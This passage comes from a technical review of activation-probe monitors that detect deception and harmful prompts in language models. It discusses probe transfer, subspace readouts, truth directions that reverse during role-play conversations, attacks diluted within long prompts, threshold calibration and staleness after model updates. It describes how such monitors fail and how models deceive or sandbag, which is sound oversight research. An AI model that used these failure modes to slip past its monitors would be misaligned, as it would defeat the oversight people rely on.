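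Most of the variation in activations has nothing to do with deception, and Kumar's result shows only that the component with the most variation is the wrong direction. According to the Paper Notes summary, a small neural network given the same activations did no better than the linear probe, reaching between 0.998 and 1.000. A non-linear readout of this kind would be the natural thing to try if one direction were too few.

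Kumar also looked for a coherent subspace with a permutation test, which checks whether a structure is stronger than chance would produce, and found no significant components within any kind of deception. Kumar interprets this as a sign that the signal is spread thinly over many components. The result gives little support for reading a stable subspace, since the test did not identify a compact set of components that represents deception.

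In another study, the number of dimensions seems to depend on the model family. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, and used a probe to tell which copy an activation came from. The study also measured the effective rank of the activations from both copies together, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. The effective rank fell to about 1 at some layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed between about 60 and 234 at every layer in the two Gemma-2 models.

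A designer can't use these numbers to choose how many directions to read, because effective rank measures the spread of all the activations, not just the difference between the two copies. A linear probe separated the copies perfectly in both families within the first three layers, so Gemma-2 did not need a wider readout despite its high rank. The rank also depends heavily on the layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was 270 at layer 3 and about 1 at layer 5.

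In Zolfaghari's controls, two copies of the model fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty were just as easy to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more, because fine-tuning itself changes the activations. The direction of that change was nearly at right angles to the one for dishonesty, though removing it made the probe somewhat less confident. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so the probe had relied largely on the wording, whatever the dimension of the trained difference.

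### Varied examples instead of more dimensions

Kumar's probes had the same weakness, and more varied training data corrected it while the probes stayed linear. Kumar tested them on text in eight unusual styles, such as slang, sarcasm and imitation Shakespeare. According to the Paper Notes summary, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27B model. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the averages rose to 0.979 and 0.983.

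A usable direction therefore already existed, but training on plain data alone had not found it. This resembles the mouse recordings, in which a decoder fitted to several days kept working longer than one fitted to a single day, except that Kumar's test styles were new to the probe. All the deceptive examples came from instructions to deceive, and in 29–41% of the main ones the model may not have deceived anyone, because it sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. The probe may therefore be detecting the instruction, in any style, rather than the lie.

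Kinds of dishonesty differ more than styles do. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could cover several kinds. They collected true and false statements of five types, from definitions to ethics. They added cases of sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and cases where the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement goes against what the user expects.

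Probes trained on any one of the five types of statement worked well on the other four but did little better than chance on the two added types, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues argue that many earlier studies drew the wrong conclusion when probes trained on one dataset failed on another. Such a failure shows that training on that dataset did not find a general direction, but one may still exist. The same objection applies to Kumar, who took failed transfer between kinds of deception as evidence against a single direction.

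Ying and colleagues then removed the general direction from the activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each worked across all the kinds, so a monitor could use any one of them without reading all five. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. They also found directions that worked for only one kind. A probe trained on a narrow dataset probably mixes general and specific directions, and the fitting procedure has no information about which will be useful later.

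The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether one can replace the other. Ying and colleagues got a much better one by weighting the cosine by the covariance Σ of the activations in the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( (w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same examples. Differences along directions in which activations hardly vary barely affect it. Most directions were of this kind, since the data effectively varied in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

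A designer cannot use this measure to anticipate an unknown kind of deception, because w_B comes from labelled examples of that kind. It is more useful for choosing which labelled datasets to add to the training mix, since a dataset adds little if its own probe gives nearly the same scores as the existing monitor. The joint probe's success also doesn't show that it would detect unknown kinds, because every kind in the test was also in its training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

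### Choosing components for data nobody has labelled

If the training examples all come from one kind of deception, a designer might still improve the probe by limiting which directions it can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Daniel Yoo and Adrians Skapars, tests how much this helps. They trained probes at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only Apollo's role-playing data, which had 231 responses after they removed the ambiguous ones. They tested on sandbagging and two insider-trading sets, Report and Confirm. In Report, the model decides whether to disclose that it used inside information. In Confirm, it has already hidden this and someone asks it directly.

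A probe trained on the full role-playing activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on Report, 0.874 on Confirm and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then computed the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations. Probes trained on the target data within those 100 dimensions reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. The components contained the necessary information, but the role-playing probe had combined them badly.

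To find out how good a role-playing probe could be, they chose components with a greedy search:

1. Start with no components.
2. Add each unused component in turn, fit a probe on the role-playing data, and measure its AUROC on labelled examples from the target.
3. Keep the component that raised the AUROC most, and repeat until no addition raises it by more than 0.001.

The researchers ran the search on four-fifths of the target data and tested the result on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served once as the test. The weights always came from role-playing examples, but the choice of components relied on target labels. The result is therefore an upper limit on what selection can achieve, and someone without those labels could not run the search. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for sandbagging. AUROC rose by 0.22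 on Report and 0.23 on sandbagging, which brought it close to that of probes trained on the target itself.

Simpler rules did not find these components. Taking the same number of components in order of variance matched the search on Confirm, where there was little to gain, but did much worse elsewhere. Ranking components by their weight in the role-playing probe gave about the same results as using the full activations. Ranking them by their weight in a probe trained on the target worked well for Report but did worse than guessing on sandbagging. A component that separates the target's classes well can still make predictions worse, because its weight comes from role-playing data, where its relation to the label may be reversed.

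The published lists of components count against a single stable subspace for deception, because the search found a different small subspace for each target. Only five components were selected for more than one target, and none for all three. Report and Confirm share none, although both concern the same act of insider trading. This might be partly because some components are nearly equivalent and the search picks whichever performs slightly better.

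Without target labels, Yoo and Skapars chose components using ratings from GPT-5-mini. For each component, the model read the eight role-playing examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest, described the contrast, and then gave a rating out of 10. No component got more than a 6, so the researchers kept the 19 that got a 6 in two separate runs.

| AUROC on new data | Report | Sandbagging |
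|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by rating | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Greedy search with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The ratings closed 78% of the gap between the full activations and the greedy search on Report, and 25% on sandbagging. A probe limited to the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both, as did one limited to the 81 components the ratings excluded. The gain on Report therefore depends on which components the probe could use, not just how many.

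These results cover one model, one layer and one training set, and the Report data include only 61 deceptive responses. Sandbagging is the best test of transfer to something new because it differs most from role-playing, and the AUROC of 0.662 on it is too low for any monitor. The paper doesn't report recall at a low false positive rate. If the scores followed the Gaussian pattern of the two-dimensional example, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.881 would catch only about a quarter of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate.

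Researchers can also compute the principal components from data that vary mainly in the property the monitor should detect. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, with the default assistant for comparison. They asked every character the same questions and averaged each character's activations. The first principal component of these averages cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. Kumar's first component was nearly useless by comparison because it came from activations that varied for many other reasons.

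Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on only the first three of these components. On most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, with the largest gains where transfer had been worst. They sometimes did worse on new examples from their training dataset, as expected, because the restriction discards information that helps only on that dataset. The researchers tested the method on two fairly small models, and the characters they chose all deceive by controlling what others learn, so the method may work better for that kind of deception than for others.

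### What a wider readout costs in false alarms

None of these restricted fits makes the finished monitor read more dimensions. A designer who expects the model to change might still prefer a score that does not depend on a single direction, such as the length of the activation's projection onto a subspace. In the two-dimensional example, length kept its accuracy at every rotation. The drawback is that length needs a higher threshold, which rises with the number of dimensions.

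To see why, centre the activations on the benign average μ, divide by the noise σ, and square the length:

T = ‖Uᵀ(h − μ)‖² / σ²

Engineers call this an energy detector. *Robust Data Interpretation for Perturbed Nulling Interferometers* (2025), a paper on telescope instruments that cancel out starlight, treats it as a lower bound on performance for an observer who knows nothing about the signal's shape. If the noise is independent and equal in size across the k directions, T follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom on benign cases and the non-central version of that distribution on harmful ones, with noncentrality parameter δ² equal to the squared separation d′². The threshold is the value that T exceeds in only the permitted share of benign cases.

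*Matched Topological Subspace Detector* (2025) gives the means and variances:

Benign: mean k, variance 2k

Harmful: mean k + d′², variance 2k + 4d′²

The means differ by d′² however many dimensions the monitor reads. In the example, d′ is 4, so the difference is 16. Each added dimension that carries no signal adds 2 to both variances. With two dimensions, a threshold of T = 7.57 gives 2.3% false positives, which corresponds to the length of 1.375 used before. With ten dimensions, the threshold must be about 20.8 to keep the same false positive rate, while the mean for harmful cases is only 26.

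The table compares length with another wide readout, the highest score among k linear probes at right angles to one another. In both columns, the whole monitor has a false positive rate of 2.3%. The right-hand column assumes that the difference between harmful and benign cases lies exactly along one of the probes.

| Dimensions read | Recall by length | Recall by highest of k probes |
|---|---|---|
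| 1 | 96% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 92% | 96% |
| 10 | 69% | 88% |
| 100 | 19% | 70% |

Using length loses a little recall even with one dimension, because −2 and 2 have the same length, so the threshold has to allow for benign noise on both sides. With all 4,096 dimensions of a typical activation, recall would be about 3.4%, barely above the false positive rate. With ten dimensions, the two groups would have to be 5.7 standard deviations apart, instead of 4, to bring recall back to 97.7%.

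The advantage of length is smaller than it seems. After a rotation by θ, a frozen linear probe in this example still catches Φ(4 cos θ − 2) of harmful cases. It does better than two-dimensional length up to about 32°, and better than ten-dimensional length up to about 51°. Tsatsos measured rotations between 17° and 35° in real models. Length is also robust only to rotations that keep the difference inside the k dimensions. In two dimensions every rotation does this, but in a real model an update could move much of the difference outside the subspace.

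The formula leaves out the fact that, in real activations, the directions with the most variation respond to many harmless things. In *VLMGuard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored prompts to models that process both images and text by a weighted squared length along the top few directions. The method needs no labels. If malicious prompts are rare, the average is close to the benign centre, and malicious prompts tend to lie further away. But when the researchers paraphrased harmless prompts by translating them into another language and back, the scores rose, and many more overlapped with those of malicious prompts.

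Fang and colleagues therefore use length only to sort unlabelled prompts into likely malicious and likely benign. They then train an ordinary classifier on the sorted prompts, which kept the paraphrased prompts separated much better than length did. A subspace can thus supply rough labels for training a monitor that doesn't itself read the subspace.

Taking the highest score from several probes loses less recall than using length when the designer knows roughly which directions matter. Natarajan and colleagues suggest this kind of combination for covering different types of deception. With 16 independent probes, recall in the example would be about 85%. Their probes overlap, so the loss would probably be smaller. The rule does badly when a case activates every probe a little and none strongly. If the difference were spread equally over ten directions, the highest score would catch 45% of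 harmful cases, while length would still catch 69%. A single linear probe fitted to such cases would add up the weak signals and catch 97.7%.

Results from AI agents suggest that a monitor can catch less at strict thresholds than Gaussian scores would predict. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran records of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations the researchers could read. A linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Gaussian scores with the same AUROC would give about 79% and 71%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% setting. Some of that drop may come from harder cases rather than the added probes. At thresholds this strict,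 a few harmless turns with unusually high scores can determine how much the monitor catches, so a designer should measure how many false positives each added direction causes on a large sample of ordinary traffic.

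## Testing the monitor in long conversations and live traffic

Most of the deception probes in the previous section scored short, separate responses. A deployed monitor may have to score the fiftieth reply in a conversation or a prompt that contains several code repositories. The model's weights stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the input. A long input can change what a direction measures, and it can also make a signal harder to detect even when the direction still picks it up.

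### A direction that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues studied changes of meaning in Gemma 3 27B. They prepared general yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represented the one it would not have chosen.

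They summarised the separation as a margin:

margin = Σ_q [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ]

Here φ is the regression's score, a⁺ is the right answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. Lowering every score by the same amount does not change the margin, so a negative margin means that wrong answers now score higher than right ones. Changing the threshold cannot correct this.

A prompt of three exchanges made the margin negative. In the first, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The other two gave wrong answers as examples. The direction then scored wrong answers to new science questions as more factual than right ones. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

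The direction may have tracked only which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelled by truth, and fitted a new direction that worked with or without the opposite-day prompt.

This sturdier direction still reversed in longer conversations, including the one about machine consciousness. Since the truth about a model's consciousness is debatable, the researchers also used a role-play about chakras, in which the AI makes spiritual claims and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

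| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% (both conversations) |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

A designer who checked the monitor only on general facts would have found little wrong with it at the end of either conversation.

The researchers replayed these conversations from scripts as if Gemma had written them, but they got a similar result when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the scores swung depending on which side was speaking. When the researchers added an exchange in which the AI criticised its own claims about chakras, the change partly reversed, but the margin did not rise above zero.

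Stories changed the model's scores much less than the conversations did. The scores hardly changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma.

The reversal was slightly weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version, so tests on small models may miss it. Choosing another layer would not have helped, because the reversal appeared at every layer where the regression could reliably read factuality. However, the evidence covers only a few conversations, and the full conversations were tested only on Gemma models.

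### Why a wider readout does not restore the sign

A wider readout, such as the length of the activation, can still fail when two groups swap places. Suppose in the two-dimensional example that true answers centre on (1, 0) and false ones on (−1, 0), with noise of 0.5 on each axis. A probe that reads the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.998, which falls to 0.002 after the swap. Length has an AUROC of 0.5 before and after, because both groups are equally far from the origin. Length still worked after every rotation in the earlier example only because the benign group stayed at the origin.

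Reversing the sign of the score would not be enough either. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the direction reversed for questions about the topic but not for general ones, so the monitor would have to detect which kind it was scoring. Let s be +1 or −1 depending on which end of the direction an answer falls, and let r be +1 where the direction has its usual meaning and −1 where it has reversed. An answer is true when s × r = 1. No linear score w₁s + w₂r + b can be positive for every true answer and negative for every false one. The scores of the two true combinations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The scores of the two false combinations, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative.

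A non-linear readout of both directions could learn to multiply s by r, but only if it is trained on labelled examples of both conditions. A wider subspace contains the signal but doesn't show which end corresponds to "true".

With such labels, a single direction may be enough. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations can't distinguish them. When Jayabahu tested this probe on conversations with rivals, its AUROC for the true bit was 0.006. A linear probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The model therefore had a direction for the bit itself, besides any directions for the required answer and the listener.

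The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have just read a copy of it. When an instructed version of the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation still recovered it, but only in later layers. This remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which designers of real monitors often lack.

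A reversal can also come from the fitting procedure. Jayabahu ran Llama-3.1-8B under 14 system prompts and fitted a new probe on the honest conversations under each one. On deceptive conversations, the AUROC of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe fitted under another prompt and frozen stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one prompt, the new probe and the frozen one both classified every honest example correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same deceptive examples. Good results on honest conversations therefore cannot show that a monitor will work on deceptive ones. Refitting does not explain Lampinen and colleagues' result, because they kept one direction throughout each conversation.

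### Truth or the role being played

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. If so, the direction may always have represented what the current speaker would present as true, rather than what is true. The two match when the speaker is an ordinary assistant. This would explain why the scores swung during the argument and why openly fictional stories had little effect.

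In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, but the two sets of answers followed different system prompts, so a probe could distinguish them by the prompt alone. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character's prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained one of the probes on honest and deceptive instructions, and its AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of a similar probe on Gemma 3 27B fell from 0.982 to 0.201.

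Another of their tests suggests that many of these probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. The system prompt required an answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored the wrong answer as more truthful.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple true and false statements and on questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly. They labelled every answer by whether it was true. This probe's AUROC was at least 0.900 on all three models they studied, whichever prompt preceded the answers. Better training data therefore fixed much of the problem without adding dimensions. But the questions that the model was told to answer wrongly resemble the opposite-day examples that failed to prevent a reversal in the same Gemma model.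 Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their probe might still reverse in a long conversation.

Other evidence suggests that role-play can leave a truth direction almost unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. The model adopted the identity every time, but its truth probe still gave low scores to claims that only people of that era believed, such as that light travels through an ether. These claims scored only slightly higher than other falsehoods on the same topics. The study probed claims in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues probed the assistant's answers, but moving the claims to the assistant's message made little difference. The studies also used different models, and a system prompt may have less effect than many turns of role-play.

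Until someone resolves this disagreement, designers can run Lampinen and colleagues' test on their own monitor. Since replayed scripts have much the same effect as real conversations, they can insert questions with known answers at several points in scripted conversations and check whether the monitor's scores keep their sign. The questions need to cover both the topic of the conversation and general facts.

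### Finding a few harmful tokens in a long prompt

Even if a direction keeps its meaning, a monitor that reads it can fail because of pooling, the way it combines the scores of many tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini mainly on prompts of under 10,000 tokens, then tested them on prompts that could approach a million. Their linear probe missed nearly every attack in the long prompts because it averaged its scores over all tokens.

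To illustrate this dilution, suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 5, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens but −0.999 in one of 900,000, almost the same as if there were no attack.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The weight is exp(q·y), where y is the token's activation after a small network has processed it and q is a learned vector. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the short prompt scores 4.96, but the long one still scores −0.90 because it contains so many harmless tokens.

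Taking the maximum, the idea behind MultiMax, avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, the monitor flags 0.02% of harmless 200-token prompts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token ones.

Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. The rest of the prompt cannot dilute a harmful passage, and a single stray token has less influence because it is averaged with its neighbours. The table compares this design with the others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the prompts as text and instructed to classify them. "Decaying average" means that the probe takes the maximum of a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token.

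| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, decaying average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
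| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The first two rows matter most for the choice between directions and subspaces. Both probes read a single direction, fitted the same way, and differ only in pooling. Changing the pooling cut the share of missed long attacks from 99% to under 2%, so the direction was already adequate. The change also caused many more false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

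Training on long prompts also solved the problem of length, but it took 22 times the resources, partly because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The windowed probe did nearly as well without those extra resources. But it missed about a quarter of the test's multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become harmful over several exchanges. The training data included only 41 such attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs both suitable pooling and varied training data.

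In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, smoothed its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, and gave the highest-scoring tokens more weight in training. The smoothing and the weighting each made attacks less likely to succeed, and combining them worked best.

These tests don't show how early a monitor would interrupt a harmful reply, because Kramár and colleagues scored only complete inputs. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies models that get stuck repeating themselves, treats classifying a finished response and detecting a failure as it happens as separate tasks. A designer who wants to stop replies midway has to record both whether and when the monitor raises an alarm.

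### Passing uncertain cases to a second classifier

Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide and overlapped. It may work well because the probe missed fewer attacks in long prompts, while Flash missed fewer in multi-turn conversations.

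If the probe's direction has reversed, harmful cases may score too low to reach the second classifier. Also sending that classifier a random sample of low-scoring cases would help reveal the reversal.

The second classifier needs its own tests on long inputs. Flash Lite, a cheaper model than Flash, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors that read the text of AI agents' sessions, which ranged from 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this.

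### Setting a threshold for rare events

Choosing a threshold means deciding which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They had raised the weight for missed attacks from 1 to 5 because the monitors missed too many. This cut the windowed probe's misses from 17% to 9% of short attacks and from 10% to 3% of long ones, but raised its false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

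False alarms need so much weight because harmful cases are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million responses are deceptive, and that a monitor has 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate:

True alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in a hundred alerts is real. For half of them to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500.

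A second classifier can remove many of the false alarms, but fewer than you would expect from its average performance. If it also had 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. But the harmless responses that reach it already look suspicious. Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless questions about security. At a 14% false positive rate, about 1,400 false alarms would remain, and only 6% of the alerts would be real.

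Operators need to measure false alarms per conversation as well as per reply. A monitor that checks every reply at a 1% false positive rate would flag 39% of harmless 50-reply conversations if its errors were independent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that share.

They also need enough harmless data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an earlier system, which used separate language models as classifiers, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. That is only 19 more refusals in the sample, but the same increase would mean 3,800 more in a million conversations.

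If a monitor flags none of n harmless examples, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. Kramár and colleagues had 33,132 short harmless examples but only 812 long ones. Their attention probe flagged none of the 812, so its true rate could still be as high as about 3,700 false alarms per million long prompts.

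## Rechecking and repairing the monitor after a model update

An update to the model's weights resembles drift in the brain more closely than any other change a monitor can face. A frozen monitor's performance after an update ranges from almost unchanged to little better than guessing.

### Numerical noise as a baseline

Activations vary slightly even without an update. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how it rounds them. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained probes for film-review sentiment and spam on three open models, then tested them with other batch sizes and numerical precisions. For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of classifications flipped.

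Probes that read the model's own output were less steady. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts flipped, mostly because the text had changed. Rounding sometimes made the model choose a different token, after which the two runs diverged. Verdicts flipped in 12.9% of cases where the generated tokens differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

The flips went in both directions about equally often, so they mostly cancelled out, and accuracy at that token changed by only 0.31 points on average. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example and stating the batch size and precision. Safety monitors may flip more often than these probes because they apply strict thresholds to harder cases.

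### Which updates make a monitor stale

Changing the weights can do far more damage. Duan tested frozen linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that the model should refuse. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and keeps the original weights fixed. Duan trained adapters for following instructions, for safety and for removing personal data, and tested each one both as an add-on and merged into the model. For the seventh LoRA update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on a quantized model.

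Each combination of model, property, update, layer and random seed is one cell. The full grid would have 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, but three forms of quantization were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as large.

Quantization caused large drops in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cells, depending on the form, and never pushed a probe's AUROC below 0.70. Fine-tuning caused large drops in 43% of cells with ordinary LoRA and 54% with QLoRA, and left about one in seven probes below 0.70. Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights, not from how the operator served them.

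The property mattered as much as the update. These figures cover all twelve updates, so the rates for fine-tuning alone are higher:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.993 | −3 points | 7.9% | 0% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −12 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −10 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
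| Personal data | 0.848 | −7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |

An operator can't predict how much a probe will degrade just from what the update was meant to change. Refusal probes barely degraded, even though some of the adapters retrained refusal. Personal-data probes degraded most, possibly in part because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions changed how the model handles such data.

Duan also trained a predictor to estimate each probe's loss before anyone tests the updated model, using facts such as the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For kinds of update missing from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a language model missing from its training data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64. An operator with many monitors can use the predictor to decide which to test first,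 but it can't replace the tests.

Duan did not test a deception monitor, and every probe read one direction, so there was no comparison between a subspace readout and a single feature. The closest comparison is from Bakker and Louizos, who repeated the refusal test with their anchor-based probes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that they found a smaller change in AUROC, but refusal was the property whose AUROC had the least room to fall.

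In a smaller check by Duan across 12 cells, probes on replies lost 0.082 of AUROC, while probes on prompts lost 0.030. The larger loss on replies matters for deception monitors because they usually read the model's replies.

### Why other probes held up better

Shire and Kim found much smaller losses of AUROC than Duan did. They froze probes for harmful prompts and tested them after 16 public updates, which included chat versions of base models and new releases of chat models. They repeated the test for two of the updates with a second dataset, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in the 18 results. Tsatsos also found little loss on chat and reasoning models made from a common base.

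The kind of update doesn't fully explain the contrast. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model with LoRA, and none of their nine runs made the average probe at their selected layer stale by Duan's criteria.

Shire and Kim, however, fitted each probe to 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over many tokens, and used held-out data to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights. Duan's probes had at most about 600 training examples, used activations from a single token, and covered all six layers without selecting among them. At layers that Shire and Kim had not selected, AUROC fell by up to 0.106, and by up to 0.157 with a weaker penalty. A carefully fitted probe may therefore keep working after updates that make a less carefully fitted one fail, but nobody has varied these choices one at a time under the same updates.

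### When the threshold fails but the ranking survives

The thresholds became miscalibrated even though AUROC was stable. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old model and kept it unchanged after the update. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 results and fell by more than half in another.

The largest rise in false positives came when a chat model replaced the base version of Mistral-7B. The share of benign prompts the monitor flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Moving from the first to the second version of the Mistral chat model cut the false positive rate to about 6% of its former level, but the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC again hardly changed, going from 0.978 to 0.973.

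Ten of the 18 results started with a base model, and these included nine of the ten rises. The starting model may not be the cause, because the old model in those tests also read the prompts as plain text, while the other tests used a chat format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that the starting model matters. It fitted probes for whether open Olmo models recognise that someone is testing them. The probe's direction was almost identical across three stages of training after the base model, with cosines of at least 0.998. The base model's direction differed from these by about 44° in the smaller model and 34° in the larger one. If a monitor is fitted on a base model, the first round of later training will therefore probably shift its direction more than subsequent rounds.

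Two numbers accounted for most of the change in false positives: the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, and the threshold is T, Gaussian scores would multiply the false positive rate by

[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

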